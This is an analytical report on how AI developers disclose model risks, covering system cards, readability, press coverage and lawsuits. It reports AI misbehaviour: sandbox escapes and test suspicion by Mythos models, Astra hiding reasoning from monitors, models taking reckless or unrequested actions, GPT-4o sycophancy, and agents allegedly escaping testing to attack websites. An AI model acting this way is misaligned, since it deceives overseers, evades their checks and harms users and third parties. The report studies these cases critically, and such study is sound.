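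Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins with what the models can do, such as solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, then covers speed and price. "Safety and alignment" is the sixth of eight headings. This order is normal for a product announcement, but a customer who stops after the introduction will learn that Fable has safeguards against misuse but nothing about whether the model itself might misbehave.

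The trade press gave safety more prominence. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) both put a safety result in the headline. A sandbox is a closed environment in which developers test a model. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 reached outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. The rate was already down to 3.3% in Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

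Pogorelec also reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. This was the most important caveat, and it reached the press but not the headlines. The advice to buyers in TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a software directory listing, repeats the low rating and adds that the model matched or beat recent models on most alignment measures. TrustList does warn that these are the company's own assessments, but it doesn't mention that the model often suspects it is being tested.

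According to the system card, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the suspicion was connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

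According to cheema, the card gives no real estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, in direction or size. The step between score and judgement is missing again. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, then the 3.1% in the sandbox tests understates what it would do in real use. If the suspicion makes no difference, or makes the model try things it would otherwise avoid, the 3.1% could be about right or even too high. Anthropic published the result that casts doubt on its tests, but too little information for readers to work out how much the suspicion affected them.

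AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is compatible with Anthropic's 43%, which came from different tests and counted only cases where the suspicion seemed to shape a choice, while AISI counted every case where the model considered the possibility. But a reader who had seen only the 43% could easily have concluded that the model takes most tests for real situations, when in AISI's tests it almost always at least considered that it might be under evaluation.

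How much this undermines the "low" rating depends on the argument for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published three months earlier, sets out the main argument, supporting its rating for misalignment with eight numbered claims. One is that the model is "very unlikely" to have a severe fault that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how the company trained its models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that each of these, on its own, shows only that such a fault is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

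Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose that three checks would each miss a hidden fault 30% of the time. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027), but if they miss it because the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, all three will miss it 30% of the time. This suspicion could affect both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models, to the extent that the experience came from tests.

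The report's other claims depend less on this. Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, so its assessment of "low" may still be correct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that assessment, although he attacks another of the card's conclusions. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

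Anthropic has changed its risk rating for its Mythos models during 2026. In April it rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models, and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The card for Mythos 5 described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. The mistake overstated the risk, but readers could not have told from the two phrases which was wrong. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

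Many of these ratings are based on comparisons with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated its alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model had no new worrying traits and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk the company had already rated very low. Comparison saves work and is often sensible, but a series of models, each only slightly riskier than the last, could end with one much riskier than anyone would have accepted at the start.

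The biology results in the Mythos 5.2 card raise the same worry. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed persistent failures of judgement. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for help with new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. OpenAI's 2025 report on o3 left the same question unanswered.

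Mowshowitz disputes the card's conclusion about AI research. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it said one reason to think the model was not yet too capable in this area was that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. In early November METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nonetheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. If METR and Anthropic are measuring the same thing, 1.9 is so close to 2 that the answer depends on the method of measurement, and Anthropic ought to explain its method in detail.

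The outside review printed in the card could not settle this. METR (2026) describes the review as observations from 23 September, based on access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It directs readers to the later assessment, which drew on much more internal information. METR drafted the review without payment, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

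### The developers' side

Developers began publishing most of this material before any law required it, but the law has since changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. These requirements could make frameworks more reliable, but they also give companies a reason to promise less, because a promise to "consider" something is hard to violate.

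Security and competition also justify some omissions. A detailed list of the gaps in a developer's monitoring would help an attacker, and details of training methods can help rivals. Anthropic's August report has a section on the scope of its redactions.

Openness also attracts criticism. Most of the complaints about Mythos 5.2 rely on figures that Anthropic chose to publish, and cheema could not have written about the 43% figure if the company had never measured test suspicion. An auditor who only counts faults in published documents will be hardest on the companies that publish the most. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute partly avoid this problem by marking companies down for what they leave out, and Anthropic came first in both ratings.

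Neither security nor competition explains why developers so rarely say what result would have changed their minds. Before its next biology exercise, Anthropic could announce that it will apply stronger safeguards if any team's report scores above, for example, 6 out of 10 for feasibility, without revealing anything about how to make a weapon. A stronger objection is that tests become less informative over time, so a company might commit to a threshold that soon means little. In that case, it could replace the test and publish its reasons.

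## Whether non-experts can read the technical documents

Even a system card that fully supports its conclusions informs only the people who can find a result in it and understand it.

### How long the cards are

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a model card to fit on one or two pages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, has 317 numbered pages, and its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has 212. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has 80 pages. Google's card for Gemini 3 has 26, according to a discussion in July 2026.

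Page counts somewhat overstate how much a non-expert needs to read. Anthropic's June card ends with a list of websites that the company blocked during one test, and another 56 pages cover capabilities such as coding. But a reader who only wants to know whether the model misbehaves still faces a 119-page chapter on alignment. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), a post for the newsletter Free Systems, reports that the system cards in its collection averaged about 30,700 words, which would take a little over two hours to read at a typical speed. Anthropic's were the longest on average.

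A shorter card is not necessarily more candid. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, called OpenAI's card "a light read" by his standards, and complained that it lacked a lot of what Anthropic's cards contain. According to Campsie and colleagues, xAI published no extensive card for any Grok model before Grok 4.6 in August 2026.

Most readers don't need the whole document, because the developers put a summary at the front that anyone with ten minutes can read. Anthropic's was two pages long in June and four in September. OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 card with "the six most important things to know", in under two pages.

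Readers can still miss a finding in a summary that short. OpenAI begins its first point on GPT-5.6 by saying that the models are much better at cybersecurity tasks but below the company's highest danger level. In the last sentence of that point, it says that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user hadn't asked for, though it still did so rarely. Someone who skimmed the opening of each of the six points would not learn this.

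### What a readability formula measures

The usual way to measure whether a text is hard to read is to count the lengths of its sentences and words. The best-known formula, Flesch-Kincaid, was the work of researchers who wanted to match US Navy manuals to sailors' reading ability. It converts the two averages into a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

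A result of 8 means that a typical 13- or 14-year-old should manage the text. Anything above 12 calls for some university education.

Anthropic described the same finding about Mythos 5 in two places. In the system card's summary, it wrote that the model's behaviour in tests was "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview" but better than that of every other Claude model. In the launch post, it wrote that the level of misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", and explained in parentheses that misaligned behaviour includes deception and helping a user to misuse the model.

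The full sentence in the system card has 25 words and 43 syllables, counting "4.8" as one word of three syllables. The grade is therefore 0.39 × 25 + 11.8 × (43 ÷ 25) − 15.59, or about 14.5. The table gives the same calculation for the launch post, with and without the parenthesis.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | 25 | 43 | 14.5 |
| Launch post | 43 | 77 | 22.3 |
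| Launch post without the parenthesis | 23 | 41 | 14.4 |

This measure is obviously wrong to rate the launch post as much harder to read than the technical document, at a level that requires about ten years of study after high school. The whole difference comes from the parenthesis, which adds eight grades to the score but is the only part of either sentence that tells a newcomer what Anthropic was testing for.

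One sentence is far too short for a reliable readability score, and a fair comparison would use whole sections. No published study appears to have done this for system cards, although researchers have long applied readability formulas to privacy policies and scientific abstracts. Such a study would be easy to do, but a low grade level would not show that the public could understand the cards.

Reading grades can be misleading partly because a specialist term can be short. Few adults outside the field know that "sandbagging" means deliberately doing badly on a test to seem less capable, yet "The model sandbagged the test" gets a reading grade of 2.9, about right for an eight-year-old.

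Comparisons cause another problem, which syllable counts don't detect. Both of Anthropic's sentences compare Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, which helps only if the reader knows how Opus 4.8 behaved. The system card at least adds that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview, which the launch post's paragraph on alignment leaves out. Anthropic also reports in the system card's summary that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The launch post's paragraph omits this too, although the finding isn't too technical for a launch post.

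Numbers can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short companion to the system card for its GPT-6 Astra model, reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. The overview doesn't give the number of flags, so a reader can't tell whether Astra received two or an alarming 2,000. OpenAI did better in July, when it predicted that sexual content that breaks its rules would increase by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gave the rates, 0.05% and 0.07%, which show that the increase is about two extra cases in 10,000.

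Other figures in the GPT-5.6 card take some work to interpret. The main measure in one set of tests is "not_unsafe", the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules. For gore, GPT-5.5 scored 0.800 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708. The reader has to subtract each score from one to learn that violations rose from 20% to about 29%. The reader also has to notice, a few lines earlier, that OpenAI built these tests from cases its existing models handled badly, so neither percentage is the violation rate in ordinary use.

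### Tests with readers

The better way to find out whether people can use a document is to give it to them with a task. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) did this with a related document, the impact assessment report, in which a company describes the likely benefits and harms of a particular use of AI.

The researchers began with three focus groups, in which 12 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public read a report on an invented system that finds crime hotspots from CCTV footage. The groups then designed their own short versions of the report. The researchers used these to develop a card that lists the system's purpose, its risk level under the EU's AI Act, its benefits, its risks, what the company is doing about each risk, and where to report a problem.

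The researchers then tested the card online with 235 people from the same three groups, choosing members of the public to match the US population by age, sex and race. Each participant received either the card or the full report and wrote an email for or against a proposed AI system. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails in all three groups, including the developers and compliance experts, who should have been able to understand the full report. Members of the public liked the card most.

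This is good evidence that a short document can be more useful than a long one to people making a decision. It is weaker evidence about system cards, because an impact assessment covers one use of AI, while a general-purpose model has thousands. The harms of a CCTV system are much easier to fit on a card than those of a model that can write software, discuss suicide and answer questions about viruses. Someone could also write a good email without knowing everything the card left out.

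Bogucka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues that is more relevant here because it used model cards. Non-experts found long versions harder to understand than a short one, but the short version made them trust the AI slightly less. This gives a company that wants customers a small reason to prefer the long version. Lower trust is bad for customers only if the AI deserved more, and the experiment's summary does not show whether it did.

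A plainly written document can still give readers the wrong kind of information. Bogucka and colleagues cite research by Kawakami and colleagues, who found that the technical details in AI documentation often do not match the decisions that regulators and civil society groups have to make. A regulator deciding whether a school may use a chatbot gets little help from the chatbot's score on graduate-level chemistry questions, however clearly the developer explains it.

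In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to give different readers different views of the same evidence. They reviewed 52 papers on how to report AI tests and interviewed a dozen people, including engineers, professional evaluators and people who work on policy. They then built a public website with one mode for researchers and another for policy readers. It covers more than 5,800 models and about 100,000 test results.

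The website lets a reader trace a score back to what the tester measured. For example, a reader can find that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics test, was for a version called MATH-500 and came from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The site also warns readers when the published record lacks basic settings that another tester would need to repeat the test. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

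These figures make it less likely that vocabulary is the public's main difficulty. If a developer has not published the settings, a plain-language mode cannot supply them, and experts lack them too. Reuel and colleagues interviewed professionals about what they need from a report but did not test whether members of the public understood one. Their study therefore supports the policy mode as a sensible design but does not yet show that it works.

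Neither study provides the most direct evidence of whether non-experts can understand these documents. A researcher could give 200 ordinary users the summary of a recent system card and ask them what the model did wrong, how often it did it, and whether they would now use it differently. This would cost very little compared with the tests that developers already run.

### Trading cards

In September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released models within about a week, Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful parts of each model's documents onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They had gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards.

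They found obstacles besides length. Some developers wrote mostly about capabilities, while others gave much more space to safety tests or to how the model behaves. Some reported dozens of measurements and others a handful. Even when two companies used the same test, they might have given their models different tools or different amounts of time to answer, so the scores were not comparable. On older tests, the best models all scored close to the maximum, so small differences between them meant little.

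Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the resulting website, has 28 cards from nine developers. The card for GPT-6 Astra has a picture, a large "CAP 99" in the corner and a special ability called "Beyond the Ceiling". It also has a useful line in plain English saying that Astra does well at advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games but leaves a lot of work unfinished in tests of business processes.

The format's main weakness as a guide to risk is that it works best for results with a score. Campsie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most important claims, such as OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model", are much harder to compare than a mathematics result. A score out of 100 can't capture a model's tendency to behave better when it detects a likely test, and a card that gave one would be misleading.

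### Journalists and newsletter writers

Few people will read a system card, so most rely on others to read it and explain what it says. The best known of these reviewers is Mowshowitz, whose reviews Campsie and colleagues describe as often book-length. They admire the reviews, but also take the need for them as a sign of how hard the original documents have become to follow.

A good intermediary challenges a company's conclusions as well as summarising them. Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, which a developer's own summary is unlikely to do. But he writes for people who already follow the subject. He says in that review that he has covered many system cards and now focuses on what is new, and the review still has 37 sections. His post on the previous release, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* on his blog Don't Worry About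 the Vase, is meant to be "broadly readable" but assumes some familiarity with system cards. He suggests that confused readers ask Fable, Opus or Sol.

Anyone with a chatbot can now ask what "sandbagging" means or have a 300-page model card explained in everyday language, so technical wording is a smaller barrier than it was a few years ago. Chatbots help less with findings that a reader doesn't know to ask about, and using them means relying on a developer's product to explain the risks of developers' products. A cautious reader could at least ask one company's chatbot about another company's model card.

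Journalists reach more people, in far fewer words. After OpenAI released Astra, Gonzales (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, an article for the trade site eWeek, that the more consequential details were in the safety disclosures, where OpenAI acknowledged that the model had become harder to monitor. One hopes for such reporting from the press because it directs customers past the launch claims to the finding that OpenAI was least likely to advertise.

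Other coverage supports the objection that a short summary can mislead more than a long report. Android Central's headline, "OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check", is reassuring, but the line below it warns that Astra is "capable of hiding its reasoning from internal monitors". The warning is true, but it omits OpenAI's explanation that the evidence came largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. A reader could easily think that OpenAI had caught Astra hiding its reasoning on its own initiative.

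The developers' summaries have the same problem, sometimes in the other direction. OpenAI's overview of Astra, published on 3 September, says that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the full card, OpenAI adds that the tests have limits, including that the model may recognise a test. The overview omits this caveat, so its readers get a more confident claim than readers of the card.

Brevity does not seem to be the cause in either case. Android Central could have written: "When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors." That is 13 words, and it keeps the condition. OpenAI's overview runs to several hundred words and had room for one more sentence about test recognition. It also had room for "Pareto improvement" and "steganographic CoT reasoning", which OpenAI could have cut or put more simply. (The first means getting better in one respect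 without getting worse in another. OpenAI does explain the second, as hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.)

In the same overview, OpenAI describes a serious danger plainly enough for a hospital manager to understand and act on. It explains that Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

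A long report protects people from a bad summary only if somebody compares the two. In *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?*, Cleaveland and Newman (2023) credited OpenAI for its 60-page card on GPT-4 but judged it unlikely to be relevant to an average user. ChatGPT's opening screen, which users did see, listed three limitations: it might "occasionally" produce incorrect information, it might "occasionally" produce harmful or biased content, and it knew little about events after 2021. OpenAI admitted in the card that its safety measures were limited and in some cases brittle, but a user would have had to open a technical document to find that out, and had no particular reason to do so.

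The objection to short summaries is therefore a reason to publish the long report alongside them, so that specialists can catch mistakes. Publishing only the long report would not prevent short summaries, because journalists and bloggers would write their own. A reader who doubted Android Central's line about Astra could check it against OpenAI's overview in a few minutes. If OpenAI had published only the system card, which Free Systems puts at 28,000 words, hardly anyone would have checked.

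## Internal documents compared with public statements

Internal documents are the strongest evidence for the charge that a company's statements about risk are public relations, because they can show what someone at the company knew and when. If a safety manager warns of a danger in January and the company tells customers in March that the product is safe, critics no longer have to guess what the company knew from how it worded its statement.

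Internal documents can still mislead. Whoever leaks them or files them in court chooses which ones the public sees, and one employee's warning may not be the company's settled view. Companies can also teach their staff what not to write down, so a critic who finds no incriminating memo has learned very little. *INDRA* (2026), which describes a search tool for the archives of the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries, mentions "caution in writing" seminars that tobacco lawyers organised.

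It also matters who is making a claim. An allegation is a claim that one side in a lawsuit hopes to prove, an admission is something the company concedes, and a finding is what a court or regulator concludes after hearing both sides. The material on Meta and OpenAI below contains allegations, admissions and some internal messages whose meaning is disputed, but no findings.

### The tobacco precedent

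Critics who suspect an industry of hiding what it knows often compare it to the tobacco companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, uses the comparison to argue for more transparency about AI.

Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the early 1950s, and in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. One tobacco executive explained the industry's strategy with the words "Doubt is our product". In 1954, manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed how uncertain the science was, while research they funded privately confirmed the link between tobacco and disease. They also supported research organisations that would call for more studies, which made the question look open.

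The strategy affected the law as well as public opinion. The first warning the US government required on cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack.

Lawsuits exposed the deception. In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with the attorneys general of 52 states and territories, and over the first 25 years they paid an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion. The surviving records are vast. A search for the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", the industry's program for training its employees and allies to deliver cigarette-friendly messages, returns 2,936 documents.

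Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that policymakers and outside experts should have access to AI developers' internal risk assessments. They argue that somebody independent must also check what companies claim, because disclosure alone did not stop tobacco companies from confusing people about evidence that was already public. Where companies are secretive about safety, people who are hurt will predictably sue, and in the tobacco case the truth came out only after decades of disease. They say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies.

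### Four ways to manage evidence of risk

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall sort the methods of industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals into four types, and argue that AI developers may have incentives to use them too. The table gives an example of each type from Bommasani and colleagues' account of the tobacco industry's history.

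| Type | What the company does | Tobacco example |
|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Influences which research happens and how | Supporting research organisations that would call for more studies |
| Information visibility | Controls who sees the results, inside and outside the company | Keeping its own research on the harm of smoking from the public |
| Perceived credibility | Shapes how people interpret evidence of risk and how far they trust it | Paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty |
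| Acknowledgement | Avoids or limits recognition of the risk | Lobbying for a one-line warning |

Withholding and burying both reduce visibility, and softening limits acknowledgement. The other two types are harder to detect from what a company publishes about its models. A company can attack an outsider's study without mentioning its own product, and if it never runs a test, it has no result to withhold. According to a former OpenAI employee, the clearance process discouraged some researchers from starting projects, which affected information generation whether or not anyone intended it.

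A company's control over who sees internal warnings also matters. If a safety team's warning never reaches the executive who speaks to the press, that executive can sincerely reassure the public. A critic who has the team's memo would still need to show that the executive read it to prove that the executive knowingly misled the public.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The clearest leak so far is an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters reported on in August 2025. It set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", write false medical information, and argue that Black people are less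 intelligent than white people. The document recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children. He said such conversations should never have been allowed and acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them but declined to share the new version.

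It is hard to believe that the permission was just a drafting slip, even in a 200-page manual whose approvers may not have read every example. The rules also barred chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had evidently thought about where to draw the line. If Stone's defence is right, Meta's public description of its policies did not match the instructions it gave to the people training its chatbots.

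The document shows what Meta permitted, but not whether anyone there had warned that it was dangerous. Evidence of such warnings came from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, who accuses Meta of failing to protect children from sexual material on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026 the court made public internal messages that the state had obtained through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that, according to these documents, Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations, according to a longer version of the story carried by LexisNexis.

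Some of the messages are about a different danger, adults creating romantic AI companions portrayed as under 18. The Western Journal, citing the Guardian, quotes Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, who wrote in January 2024 that he did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Meta's global head of safety, Antigone Davis, wanted to block it because "it sexualizes minors". According to a summary of a meeting the next month, Zuckerberg thought the "narrative should be framed around" principles including choice and non-censorship.

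Meta accuses the state of "cherry-picking documents", and the published messages do include some facts in Zuckerberg's favour. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls, which one employee said staff had "pushed hard" for.

These messages are good evidence of what people at Meta knew, because they are named and dated. But the comparison lacks a public statement from about the same time that played down the danger. The remark about framing the narrative shows that Meta's leadership was thinking about presentation, as every company does, but not that Meta then told parents something its own staff believed to be false.

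### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI has described one of its own mistakes without a leak or a court order. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

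OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" but did not mention any concerns among its staff before the launch. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called this account "relatively thin".

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared three days later and explained much more. OpenAI said it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably weakened the main training signal that had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had good results, but some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch the update despite their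 impressions, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call."

The warning OpenAI overrode was vague, by its own account. The testers were worried about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. So OpenAI has admitted ignoring a sign of trouble, but not knowing that the update would validate people's doubts or encourage them to act on impulse, two of the effects it later described. Its other admission may be more serious. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", yet the company did not require models to pass a test for it before release. In Ezell and Bucknall's terms this is a failure of information generation, though OpenAI's account gives no reason to think anyone avoided such a test on purpose.

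OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated the update badly. It expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and its release notes included too little detail about what had changed. A user whom ChatGPT suddenly began praising that weekend could easily have taken the praise at face value.

Willison (2025) was "delighted" with the second account and compared it to a good post-mortem of a technical outage. The account deserves the praise, since few companies volunteer that their own testers had doubts about a product. OpenAI was still investigating when it published the first account, which may innocently explain the missing detail. But even the second account is OpenAI's own summary. The company did not publish the testers' notes or say how many of them had doubts, so readers cannot check its claim that the warnings were mild.

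### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Later that month Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states had asked the company for information on a wide range of topics. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit...* (2026), a press release, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "concealing serious risks" and "suppressing internal safety warnings". If Florida could prove this, its case would be close to those against the tobacco companies. However, the office's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, contains less inside information than the press release suggests. Except for those about OpenAI's public statements, Florida makes its claims "upon information and belief",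 meaning that it believes them but does not know them first-hand. Its internal material comes mostly from journalists, above all from a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, and from court testimony.

| What Florida alleges | The evidence it cites |
|---|---|
| OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI, and gave it 1–2% | The New Yorker article |
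| Chief executive Sam Altman said that company lawyers thought a 2023 model needed no safety review | A message quoted in the New Yorker, in which OpenAI's top lawyer was "confused where sam got that impression" |
| OpenAI put products and revenue first, and safety third | An email to the board from Jan Leike, a safety researcher, quoted in the New Yorker |
| Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" to colleagues | A memo by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, from a transcript of his sworn testimony |
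| OpenAI rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to launch a day before Google | A press article quoting an employee: "We basically failed at the process" |
| OpenAI knew from 2023 that its models might give advice on committing crimes | OpenAI's own published report on GPT-4 |

Much of this is about whether Altman was honest with colleagues and the board. That bears on whether the public should trust him, but whether OpenAI told its users the truth about ChatGPT is a separate question. The claim about GPT-4o is more relevant to that question. Florida alleges, without giving a source, that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It then quotes an employee who complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

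Florida also wrongly applies one of OpenAI's admissions to earlier versions of GPT-4o. It quotes OpenAI's statement that the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" to describe the model that several people had used before they came to harm. One of them was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. But OpenAI was describing its update of 24 April 2025, and Florida's own evidence indicates that Raine died before then. Florida says he died on the day of a public interview with Altman, and the recording it cites is dated 15 April. The admission doesn't cover earlier versions, though they may well have been too agreeable, and OpenAI's remark about long-running discussions suggests that some staff thought so.

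OpenAI itself published the GPT-4 report in the last row of the table, so the Florida Attorney General's Office cannot use it to show that the company kept the danger secret. Florida can, however, compare the report with the advertising, in which OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and, according to the complaint, did not disclose that the chatbot makes mistakes. ChatGPT's opening screen in 2023 did tell users that it might "occasionally" produce harmful content, which is vaguer than the report's "advice on committing crimes". If Florida is right about the advertisements, its best documented complaint is that OpenAI buried and softened its warnings, and Florida could have made that case without any internal documents.

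Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, all but one with Republican attorneys general. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of "lying to Iowans" by claiming the product is safe.

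OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The reply is a reasonable answer to the claim that OpenAI neglected safety, but it does not address Bird's claim that the company lied about safety.

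California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, comes closest to comparing what a company knew with what it told the public. It concerns internal tests of AI agents, some of which attacked another company's systems in July. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing.

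If both claims are accurate, OpenAI gave the public a more reassuring account than it gave a regulator. That conclusion could change depending on when OpenAI gave the public assurance and what counts as losing control. If OpenAI gave the assurance before it discovered the failures, it was wrong but not dishonest. Losing control could mean anything from an agent opening a website it was supposed to avoid to an agent breaking into someone else's computers. The figure is also California's allegation about what OpenAI admitted.

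### How far the tobacco comparison holds

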